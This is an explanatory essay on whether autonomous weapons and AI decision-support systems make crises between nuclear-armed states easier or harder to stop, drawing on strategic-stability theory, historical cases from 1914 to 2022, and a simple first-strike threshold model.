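# Autonomous weapons, AI decision support and the risk of crisis escalation

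## What strategic stability, escalation and off-ramps are

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer reported in 2025 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Some of this investment goes into autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Some goes into decision-support systems, software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides. Researchers disagree about whether such systems make a crisis between nuclear-armed states easier or harder to stop, and most of the terms they use come from Cold War nuclear strategy.

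### Stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first or to race for the means to do so. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on emerging military technologies, trace it to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, where each side's nuclear weapons gave the other a reason for restraint. If a state can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability, its rival gains nothing by striking first. Submarines at sea and missiles on moving trucks are important to this capability because they are hard to find, so an attacker cannot count on destroying them.

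Many definitions of strategic stability are narrow. Trinkunas and Lin's covers only the incentive to use nuclear weapons during a conflict, and SIPRI's covers only the first strike. A wider definition also includes the arms race, because new weapons change what a first strike could achieve.

Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first during a crisis. It is weak when leaders believe both that war is coming and that whoever waits will lose the means to retaliate. Arms-race stability concerns the years before a crisis, and it holds when neither state sees a need for more or better weapons to keep its deterrent believable. China's present build-up is an example of arms-race instability. The SIPRI researchers think one cause is probably Chinese concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which the researchers expect to become increasingly autonomous. One kind of stability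 can improve while the other worsens, since a larger Chinese arsenal may feed an arms race now and still leave Chinese leaders less afraid of a first strike in some later crisis.

Crisis stability also depends on how each state deploys its nuclear forces and who can order their use. Russia and the United States keep nuclear forces that they can launch within minutes on warning of an attack, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while in China the order may have to come from a collective body. The same false alarm would therefore leave some governments with much less time to decide, and fewer people who could object, than others.

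### Escalation and its ladder

*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. More bombing of the same kind therefore need not be escalation, and a small act can be a major escalation if it crosses a line the other side has drawn. In 1995, when NATO aircraft were attacking the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target simply because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major new step in the war.

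The usual picture of escalation is a ladder. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew it up in 1965 with 44 rungs, from the first signs of a crisis to all-out nuclear war, and most of the rungs involve nuclear weapons. Moving up the ladder, by using heavier weapons or attacking more sensitive targets, is vertical escalation. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague think tank HCSS, adds horizontal escalation, which means spreading the conflict to a new place or a new domain such as space or computer networks.

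The ladder is a useful introduction to escalation but an inaccurate model of it. Mazarr and colleagues object that it presumes both sides see the same rungs, put them in the same order and agree on which rung they are on. It also makes escalation look easier to control than it is, because people climb ladders deliberately. In their account, conflicts tend to grow because one side or the other usually expects to do better by widening the fight, and a limit, once broken, is hard to restore.

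States cross thresholds in different ways, and the remedy depends on which way it was.

- **Deliberate escalation** is intended. In 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that this might bring the United States into the war, because its leaders hoped to cripple the British economy first.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from an intended act whose effect on the rival was not foreseen. In late 1950 General Douglas MacArthur drove north through Korea towards the Chinese border. Washington did not expect the advance to bring China into the war, and it did.
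- **Accidental escalation** follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London in error. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Threats can deter deliberate escalation but do little against inadvertent escalation, in which leaders do not know they are about to cross a line and need to be told. Mazarr and colleagues note that understanding the enemy helps less against accidental escalation than preventing the mistake itself. The side on the receiving end seldom knows which kind of escalation it faces. In a war or an intense crisis, Mazarr and colleagues write, it will more likely than not presume that the other side escalated deliberately.

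None of this shows that accidents commonly start wars. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but finds that few wars in history began without policymakers' authorisation. On this view, leaders still decide whether to go to war after an accident.

### Weapons, advisers and the loop

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows American policy. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered a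 further update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to draft an instrument on such weapons but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

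Military writers describe human control by where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person has chosen the target. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone whose crew sits in a ground station, works this way. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can run the whole cycle while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships does this in its automatic mode, because sailors would not have time to approve each burst against an incoming missile. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area, homes in on radar emissions and dives into the transmitter. The Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode are autonomous weapons, but the Reaper is not.

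The labels "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points to weapons that can already run fully autonomously but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. An outside observer, such as a rival navy, can see the weapon but not the policy, so it may have to guess whether the weapon is running fully autonomously.

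Decision-support systems inform human decisions but do not fire weapons. The SIPRI researchers sort them by function. Descriptive systems organise data, for example into a picture of which ships are where. Predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Some predictions are much harder than others. Software may be good at calculating where a ballistic missile will land, which is a physics problem, but bad at inferring whether the government that launched it intends to escalate further. The researchers also warn that even a purely descriptive system can push a commander towards an escalatory conclusion through the way it presents information. Keeping a human in charge of the decision therefore does not remove the software's influence on it.

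The line between autonomous weapons and decision support is less clear in practice than on paper. If software finds the target, ranks it, proposes the strike and passes on the order, the human role may shrink to a single approval. CSIS discusses treating such a kill chain, the sequence from detection to attack, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The distinction is still worth keeping because an autonomous weapon can start an incident without anyone's consent, whereas decision-support software can do so only through someone's judgement.

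### Off-ramps

An off-ramp is a way to stop or reverse escalation. For an off-ramp to work, it must exist, someone must notice it in time, that person must be able to choose it, and the other side must be able to recognise it as an off-ramp. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The crisis of July 1914, which ended in the First World War, has an example of each failure.

On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II, hoping that Britain might keep France out of the war, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia alone. Moltke told him that it could not be done. The staff had prepared only a deployment to the west, through Belgium, so the Kaiser did not have this way out.

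A few days earlier, Wilhelm had seen a way out, but too late. Serbia had sent a conciliatory reply to Austria-Hungary's ultimatum on 25 July. Wilhelm read it only on the morning of the 28th, concluded that it removed every reason for war, and proposed that the Austrians occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and halt there. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day.

Tsar Nicholas II had a different difficulty, because he knew what the more cautious step was but could not hold to it. On 29 July he withdrew an order for general mobilisation and settled for a partial one against Austria-Hungary only. His generals and his foreign minister argued that a partial mobilisation would wreck the full one if Russia later needed it, and the next day he gave way.

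Restraint can also be hard to recognise. On 31 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas telegraphed Kaiser Wilhelm that his troops would take no provocative action while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. He may well have meant it, but a mobilised army that intends to wait looks much like one that intends to attack, and German planning depended on beating France before Russia was ready. Germany declared war on Russia the next day.

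Historians still disagree about how much the governments of 1914 wanted a way out, and an off-ramp does not help leaders who prefer war. With that caveat, the four conditions offer a fairly precise way to assess how a machine affects a crisis. Faster warning could help leaders notice a way out, while pre-delegation, meaning authority to fire given in advance, could remove that choice before they know they have it.

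### One incident, five links

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, both patrol a disputed strait. One of A's drones fires a missile at one of B's frigates and kills several of the crew. The drone is an autonomous weapon, and a supervisor ashore can call off its attacks. Whether this ends in an apology or a war depends on five links in a chain.

**Technical behaviour** is what the drone did and why. Its software may have mistaken the frigate's navigation radar for the radar that aims guns, or the frigate may really have been aiming and the drone performed as its designers intended. It also matters how many other drones carry the same software. If all of them would make the same error under the same conditions, A faces a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, a model or a data source. Another drone may then fire before anyone has explained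 the first shot.

**Operator performance** is how the supervisor used the chance to intervene. People sometimes follow a machine's advice when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to reject it (automation bias), and sometimes reject advice they should have followed (algorithm aversion). The supervisor may have trusted the drone's label on the frigate. She may also have had only two seconds to act, in which case being "on the loop" gave her little real ability to intervene.

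**Command doctrine** is the set of rules for both of them. Someone in A decided beforehand that the drone could fire in this strait without further approval, and whether an unexpected shot would send the other drones back to base or put the whole fleet on alert. If the software saves commanders ten minutes, doctrine determines whether they use them to check the report or to strike sooner.

**Adversary response** is how B interprets what happened. B's captain sees a missile but not the software behind it. A's government may say that the drone malfunctioned, but it would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. B's interpretation also depends on what the frigate was doing. Nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, satellites and launchers, an overlap that the SIPRI researchers and others in the field call entanglement. If the frigate was protecting B's missile submarines,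 B's leaders may mistake a faulty drone for the start of an attack on their ability to retaliate.

**Crisis dynamics** are the ways the two sides' moves and countermoves affect each other. B shells the drone's base, and A, which has now lost people too, cannot easily leave that unanswered. HCSS describes how escalation then feeds itself, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right even when the original stakes were small. Mazarr and colleagues list 15 factors that raise the risk of escalation, including an existing crisis, casualties that stir political anger, and allies who are making matters worse, and they insist that no single number can sum them up. In a quiet year, A might ground its drones, pay compensation and be believed, but in the second week of a blockade, B's leaders could watch the same drones fly home and conclude that A was clearing the area for something larger.

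## The case that automation makes crises harder to stop

In the strongest case against automation, critics argue that even weapons that work exactly as intended would make a crisis harder to stop once both sides had them. Much of the worry about military AI instead concerns errors, such as a drone that mistakes a frigate's navigation radar for the radar that aims its guns. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, based his 2019 article *When Speed Kills* on two features of autonomous weapons: forces that use them may operate faster, and people may have less control over choices on the battlefield. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines his talk on the article.

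Most specialists think automation makes crises harder to stop. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, Horowitz described the belief that AI strengthens strategic stability as by far the minority position, though he does not fully hold the majority view himself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out arguments on both sides and finds no evidence that could yet decide between them, because states have barely begun to put AI into their nuclear forces. The case therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, supported by a few analogies.

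### Speed and the first shot

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes the argument in the most detail. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The paper starts from the delay in remote control. A remotely piloted drone sends pictures to its crew, who decide what to do and send back a command. The radio link can add up to a few seconds, and the decision can take a few minutes. A drone that decides for itself avoids both delays, so it will usually fire first in a duel with a remotely piloted one.

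Whole armies can have the same advantage. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (October 2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a force that changes the battlefield faster than its enemy can react, so the enemy is always responding to what happened six hours ago. His example is the American advance on Baghdad in 2003.

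That is a reason to buy such weapons for a war, but it is a danger in a crisis, when nobody has yet fired. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous drones close together when both governments think war may come. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that holds back may be destroyed before it can respond. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off the shooting, but so could a sudden turn by the other swarm that the software detected correctly.

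Neither side can test in advance how its autonomous weapons would interact with an opponent's, because that would require the opponent's software. Altmann and Sauer compare this interaction with that of two Amazon sellers' pricing programs, which in 2011 reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed and stepped in. The price had taken weeks to climb and nobody had bought the book, so the case shows how two automatic rules can drive each other to an extreme but is little evidence of how often weapons would do so.

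Altmann and Sauer also expect deliberate attacks to become more common. A government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, small drones are cheap, and a swarm that arrives from many directions is hard to stop. They concede that none of these factors is radically new and that states do not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. Their argument rests on the combination, and much of it depends on swarms staying hard to stop. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether countermeasures such as jammers, lasers and microwaves will defeat drones. If they do, much of the advantage of attacking first disappears.

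### Why rivals speed up too

A state that would rather keep people in charge may still hand decisions to machines if a rival does. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate authority only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. According to Altmann and Sauer, he then conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate could force the United States to reconsider. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, repeated a blunter question of Work's in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, published in December 2025. Work asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines decide badly but faster.

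The remark matters because the pressure can work even if the machine's judgement is poor. Both states might prefer that people approve every shot, but each might still refuse to be the only one to follow that rule. Scharre has heard proposals for a speed limit on war and likes the idea, but does not know how anyone would put it into practice.

Decision-support systems extend the pressure to act quickly from the drone to the headquarters. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, expects commanders to rely on a machine's recommendation when waiting for a detailed analysis would slow them down, and leaders to feel compelled to authorise responses before they understand what has happened. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that a hurried commander may choose from options drawn up by an algorithm, which may leave out more inventive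 ways of settling the matter. Leaders could then miss an off-ramp of the kind described in the previous section.

Horowitz argues that if a government fears losing a conventional war in days, it may also fear having no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces. To protect itself, it can plan to launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land, or delegate launch authority in advance. Both measures make the deterrent more reliable but leave less room to correct an error. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure fall back on quick, intuitive judgement. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) argues that the biases that then take over tend to favour aggression.

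### What a rival cannot see

A government in a crisis has to guess the other side's intentions, partly from how its forces behave. Automation makes that behaviour harder to interpret. The rival can see the weapon but not its settings, and Altmann and Sauer note that the difference between remote control and autonomy may be one checkbox on an operator's screen, which someone could change back minutes after an inspector left. When a drone fires, the rival cannot tell whether an officer chose the target, a political leader approved it, or nobody did. Garcia adds that states keep their military AI secret, which encourages others to assume the worst. This is consistent with RAND's finding that the victim of an attack will probably presume it was deliberate.

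Autonomous weapons may also be poor at showing restraint and at recognising it. Scharre doubts that more autonomy would have made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 safer. A government can tell a ship's captain to defend the ship but not to start a war, and the captain can follow this vague order sensibly because he or she understands what a war would mean. Scharre is unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. Rautenbach cites a related warning from other researchers that autonomous systems may miss signals of de-escalation. If a frigate's crew trained its guns away from an approaching drone, a human pilot might see this as such a signal, while the drone's software might not recognise it.

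### Submarines and missile trucks

Automation could also make the submarines and mobile missiles that guarantee retaliation easier to find, without any change to nuclear weapons themselves.

Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combined their pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors laid in advance across a narrow passage, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could signal when a missile submarine went through. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend. A state could do all of this with conventional weapons.

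Such a strike would probably not work. A launcher moves on after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives, and small underwater vehicles have limited power and communicate badly through seawater. Scharre calls a disarming first strike "super unlikely", since the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at once and shoot down the few that got away. But he worries that even if the attacker has no confidence in the plan, the defender may feel vulnerable and may build more weapons or, in a crisis, launch the ones it has. Altmann and Sauer say the mere possibility of such attacks could have the same effect. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020), James Johnson expects the effect of military AI to depend about as much on what states believe it can do as on what it can do. He expects AI to strengthen the destabilising effects of existing weapons, by speeding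 up warfare and shortening the time for decisions, rather than to transform strategy alone.

Autonomous vehicles could cause inadvertent escalation. A navy might send them to hunt submarines to protect its convoys, and the rival might think its nuclear deterrent is the target. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though he gives no details. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so if he is right, such an attack does not always bring the nuclear retaliation he fears.

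Horowitz thinks automation will most tempt the states least sure of their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. If he is right, sensors that make a weak nuclear power doubt its ability to retaliate would also push it towards hair-trigger arrangements that alarm its rivals.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave this kind of mutual nervousness its classic treatment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), under the name of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A simple version needs only two numbers. Suppose that a government which strikes first pays a cost *a*, whatever its rival does. If it waits, it pays *b* if the rival attacks and nothing if the rival does not. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* × *b*, and striking looks cheaper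 when

*p* × *b* > *a*, which is the same as *p* > *a*/*b*.

With *a* = 6 and *b* = 10, the threshold is 0.6, so the government strikes only if it thinks the probability of an attack is above 60 percent. Now suppose automation makes a surprise attack twice as damaging to the side that waited, so that *b* rises to 20. The threshold falls to 0.3, and the government may strike even if it thinks the rival will probably not attack.

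Both governments in this example would most like both sides to wait, since neither then loses anything. But peace now requires more trust. It used to hold as long as each side put the chance that the other would attack below 60 per cent, and now each must put it below 30 per cent.

The fear becomes reciprocal because *p* depends on what the rival fears. Suppose A sees a 20 per cent chance that B has already decided to attack regardless of what A does. That is below both thresholds, so A would wait if this were its only worry. But A knows that B is frightened too. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B, having not already decided to attack, will do so out of fear, its estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

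When the threshold is 0.6, A still waits, because its estimate is only 0.36. B can work this out, so it has less to fear from A, and A in turn has less to fear from B. The suspicion falls back towards the original 20 per cent. When the threshold is 0.3, an estimate of 0.36 is enough for A to strike. B can work that out too, so its own estimate jumps far past 0.3, and the same small doubt leads to war.

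Each of the pessimists' arguments either lowers the threshold *a*/*b* or raises *p*, the suspected chance of an enemy strike. Swarms that are hard to stop raise *b*, the loss from being struck first. Unmanned forces lower *a*, the loss from striking first, because they spare the attacker's soldiers. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 20, the threshold is only 0.2. Opaque systems raise *p*. The Cold War model could be stable because secure submarines made retaliation certain, so striking first was about as bad as being struck. Once *a* is as large as *b*, no amount of suspicion makes a first strike worthwhile. Sensors that seem able to find the submarines lower *a* again.

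All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much any real weapon would change them. The model also leaves out the option of waiting briefly and reassessing, which governments usually try to do. It does not assume that automation makes crises harder to stop. If automation helped a state's forces survive an attack, *b* would fall, and at *b* = 8 the threshold would rise to 0.75.

### Flash war

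Scharre calls the worst case a "flash war". He argues in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), and again in the 2025 interview, that rival weapons could escalate against each other faster than people could follow. Trading programs can send a stock market tumbling in minutes in the same way, as in the flash crash of 2010. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but armies at war have no equivalent.

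Altmann and Sauer explain why a circuit breaker for autonomous weapons would be hard to make. A stock exchange can halt all trading because it has authority over every trader, but nobody has such authority over states. A state could build a breaker into its own weapons, but if its drones paused while the enemy's did not, it would lose them. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. This approach is more promising for command systems than for drones already in combat, because a state loses less by making its own nuclear launch harder than by making its drones stop shooting.

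The comparison with markets shows that fast programs can interact in ways their owners did not intend, even under close regulation. It is weaker evidence that the same would happen in war. Markets are more forgiving, since an exchange can cancel trades after a crash, but trading programs also interact all day, while rival swarms would meet rarely and mostly in places that commanders had chosen. Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons. Scharre expects small swarms in tactical roles in perhaps 15 to 20 years and something like war at machine speed in 30 or 40, with cyberspace well ahead of both.

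### Fast fights and slow decisions

The main objection is that fast combat need not force a fast political decision. A president can take two days to decide what a two-second drone fight meant. Much of war will also stay slow, as Scharre himself says. A missile may need 20 minutes to arrive, and AI does little to shorten that flight. An exchange of missile salvos would probably last hours, and even a rapid invasion takes days. Leaders who trust their forces to survive can use that time to decide, and Horowitz notes that leaders generally dislike having their options restricted.

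The pessimists reply that the local clash may remove a leader's options before anyone tells her about it. Suppose that A and B both have swarms in the strait, and one of A's drones fires on B's frigate. B's drones shoot back within a second and then, under rules that B's navy wrote weeks earlier, attack the ship that launched A's drones. Twenty minutes later an aide wakes B's president. She has all night to think, and nobody has decided to go to war, but she has lost the easiest way out of the crisis. She can no longer treat the first shot as A's accident and demand an apology, because her own forces have killed A's sailors. A's government, meanwhile, cannot tell whether she ordered the attack.

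The reply is most plausible for cyberattacks, where the physical delays mostly disappear. Scharre points out that Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. If an attack took down a network that also carried a state's nuclear communications, its leaders might lose contact with their forces and interpret that as the start of a first strike, even if they then deliberated slowly.

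How far the reply succeeds depends on where the forces are and what their commanders have allowed them to do. In the strait, the drones' speed did less damage than the rule that let them go on to attack a crewed ship. If B's navy had allowed them to destroy only what was firing at them, the president would have woken to some wrecked machines and a damaged frigate, and an apology would still have been possible. Altmann and Sauer want a treaty, rather than each navy, to settle such rules. It would keep people in control of selecting and attacking targets, even at a disadvantage in combat, because where strategic stability is at stake "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

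## The case that automation calms crises, and the case that politics decides

Altmann and Sauer want to keep some human slowness in war because it gives leaders a chance to stop. People who expect automation to calm crises also want leaders to have time, but they think fast machines can give them that time. Horowitz presents the arguments for and against this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and suspects that each side may be right at different times. Other scholars think both sides pay too much attention to machines. They think leaders' goals, and the forces and plans leaders have already chosen, decide whether a crisis escalates.

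### Minutes to decide

Horowitz's main example is missile warning. Officers need time to work out whether their sensors are showing a launch, which leaves their leader less time to decide. Software that recognised a launch sooner "could buy back time", he writes. The leader could then reason instead of reacting, and her staff would have longer to discover whether the alarm was false.

The gain matters most when time is short. The guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the traditional window for checking a warning and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide missiles, which steer around sensors and defences, could cut it to less than ten. As an invented example, suppose officers need six minutes to confirm a launch and four to reach and brief the president. She then has ten minutes to decide if the warning comes 20 minutes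 before impact, and none if it comes nine minutes before. Software that cut confirmation to two minutes would give her 14 minutes in the first case and three in the second, which is not long but leaves her some time to decide.

Extra days also help. The commentator notes that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and later dropped them.

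Software can also help a government check what a rival is doing. Early in the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces. *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, published in The Loop, argues that satellite images, including radar images, can be used to test such threats publicly. If the images show nothing unusual at the bases, other governments have some reason to treat the announcement as just talk. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin add that machine learning could help staffs pick out the few signals that matter from large amounts of data.

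In the previous section's simple model, verification lowers *p*, a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack. Earlier warning lowers *b*, the loss from being struck first, because bombers can take off and missile trucks can leave their bases.

Both gains depend on the software being right. There is no record of nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated ones, and a rival could feed the system false signals. A wrong answer would also reach the president sooner. Satellites also help attackers, although attack requires more surveillance than reassurance does. A picture a day can show that launchers have not left their garages, but to hit one on the road an attacker has to follow it almost continuously. Still, a state that has bought enough surveillance for reassurance may well go on to buy enough for attack.

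### Tired commanders and short lists

The people whom machines would assist are often in poor condition to make decisions. Horowitz observes that tired, angry and undertrained people make mistakes that cost lives. The advisers who met in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 had hardly slept. A US Army handbook on planning warns that commanders leave out important guidance as they tire during a long operation. When time is very short, it tells the commander to have the staff develop a single course of action. The commander often picks that course by intuition, and a president who then asks him or her for advice will hear about only one plan.

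Decision-support software could widen the range of options. It could compare many courses of action against the terrain, the weather and the forces available before a staff had finished working through the first, and leave the choice to the commander. It could also keep alternative plans up to date. Moltke had no such alternative to offer the Kaiser in August 1914. Staffs neglect alternative plans partly because planning takes so much work, much of which software could do. One simpler proposal is a wristband that tracks sleep and heart rate and alerts a general who needs rest before the next meeting.

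Diplomats could also benefit. Researchers at CSIS, which published *AI and the Future of Conflict*, are studying tools that sort large sets of documents, track changes between drafts of proposals and generate scenarios that "expand the negotiation space" for mediators. Trinkunas and Lin make a related point about weapons, that precise long-range conventional missiles give a leader non-nuclear ways to respond to an attack.

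A longer list of options helps only if it includes good ones and someone considers more than the first. The CSIS researchers also test for overconfidence, misreading of an adversary's intent and premature advice to use force, which suggests that they do not assume the advice will be good. Software can also be calm without being cautious. Fear of nuclear war gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to compromise in 1962, but software that cannot panic cannot feel that fear either, so any caution it shows has to come from its design or training.

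### Nobody aboard

When a state shoots down a drone, no crew dies, so the drone's owner can more easily choose not to retaliate. Studies of wargames and historical cases broadly support the idea that governments retaliate less over a lost drone than over a lost crewed aircraft.

Pessimists answer that governments will send drones where they would not have sent pilots, so there will be more clashes. Both claims can be true, and the total risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose crewed patrols in a disputed strait lead to 10 incidents a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of serious escalation, so the expected number of escalations is 0.2. If drones raise the number of incidents to 25 but cut the chance to 0.5 per cent each, the expected number falls to 0.125. If they cut the chance only to 1 per cent, the expected number rises to 0.25. Nobody has reliable figures for how much drones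 change the number of incidents or the chance that one escalates. The argument that drones calm crises also covers only the loss of a drone. If a drone kills sailors on a frigate, the anger will be at least as great as if a pilot had done it.

Horowitz extends the idea to nuclear weapons. A country with only a few launchers might feel safer with an uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for months or longer, because a rival could not catch it in port. That would raise *a*, the cost to the rival of striking first. Russia has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though analysts dispute how far its development has progressed. The US Air Force planned a crew for its B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of its nuclear forces said in 2016 that he liked having a person in the loop. His preference seems wise, since an uncrewed submarine would have nobody aboard to question a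 mistaken order.

### Trusting the machine at the right time

Almost all these benefits require people to trust the software about as much as it deserves. Horowitz expects trust to pass through three stages. Early on, users expect more than the software can deliver and stop looking for errors. After some accidents, trust can fall below what improved systems deserve. The Union army's leading generals made this mistake in the American Civil War when they kept using muzzle-loading rifles although good breech-loaders existed. With experience, users' expectations come to match the software's performance.

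The three stages do not fit neatly on either side of the debate between optimists and pessimists. An officer may trust a poor warning system too much and pass on a false alarm, or trust a good one too little and ignore its correct report that there is no attack. Horowitz thinks a little too much doubt could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. He also expects the danger to peak when a technology is good enough for militaries to deploy but still unreliable. Slow progress would keep the software in the laboratory, and very fast progress might make it reliable before many armed forces depended on it.

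This is a problem for the optimists, because their best results belong to the last stage and a crisis may come during the first. Trinkunas and Lin accept that new technology can improve deterrence in some circumstances, but they describe their contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. Not every technology goes through a period of hype, as Horowitz points out, but AI plainly has.

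He has some confidence because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them. So far, nuclear-armed states have been careful about the final decision. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control nuclear weapons. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. When War on the Rocks (2026) asked them to revisit the argument, they called the 2024 agreement a valuable first step. They added that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon, which is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used it to support operations in Iran.

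None of these promises stops a government from using AI to detect launches or to draft the options a leader sees. States that doubt their ability to retaliate have the most reason to go further, so the optimists' case is strongest for states that are confident they could retaliate, which need the least help.

### Aims before weapons

Caitlin Talmadge, an American political scientist, starts with the users of weapons in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). She uses three Cold War cases to ask whether new weapons caused escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided, and largely doubts that they did. She concludes that technology is more likely an intervening variable, meaning that another cause works through it, and a "sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient" condition for escalation.

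One of the cases is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that threatened massive nuclear retaliation. *The People Behind the Guns*, published by South Asian Voices, recounts Talmadge's interpretation of it. Leaders chose the strategy first and then sought the means, making the threat while the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary. As the weapons improved, policymakers grew more cautious about using them. If weapons drove escalation, the threats should have grown with the arsenal, but they diminished instead.

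In *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge (2023) reported a preliminary finding that where new technology did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually created the link deliberately. That agrees with the view in *Wars Are Not Accidents* that leaders still decide whether to fight after an incident. It also suggests that deliberate escalation deserves more attention than it gets in writing about AI.

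In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) argues that states use technology to pursue aims they already have. He objects that studies of new weapons tend to assume two identical states with no history. He counts 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents and says Moscow began 13 of them. He expects the United States and its allies to use new weapons mostly to defend the existing order, and thinks the greatest danger comes from weapons that would let Russia or China seize a neighbour's territory.

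Kroenig also rejects the idea that a government which fears losing its nuclear weapons must use them. He calls this a false dilemma, because governments in a crisis have other choices. The model in the previous section is open to the same criticism, since it allows a government only to strike or to wait. With *a* = 6 and *b* = 20, the government struck once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 30 per cent. Suppose it could also disperse its missile trucks, at a loss of 2, and so cut the loss from being struck first to 8. The expected loss from dispersing would be 2 + 8*p*, which is lower than the loss of 6 from striking as long as *p* is below 0.5. In the earlier example, mutual suspicion pushed the estimate to 0.36 and caused a war, but at that estimate a government with the third choice would disperse its trucks instead of striking.

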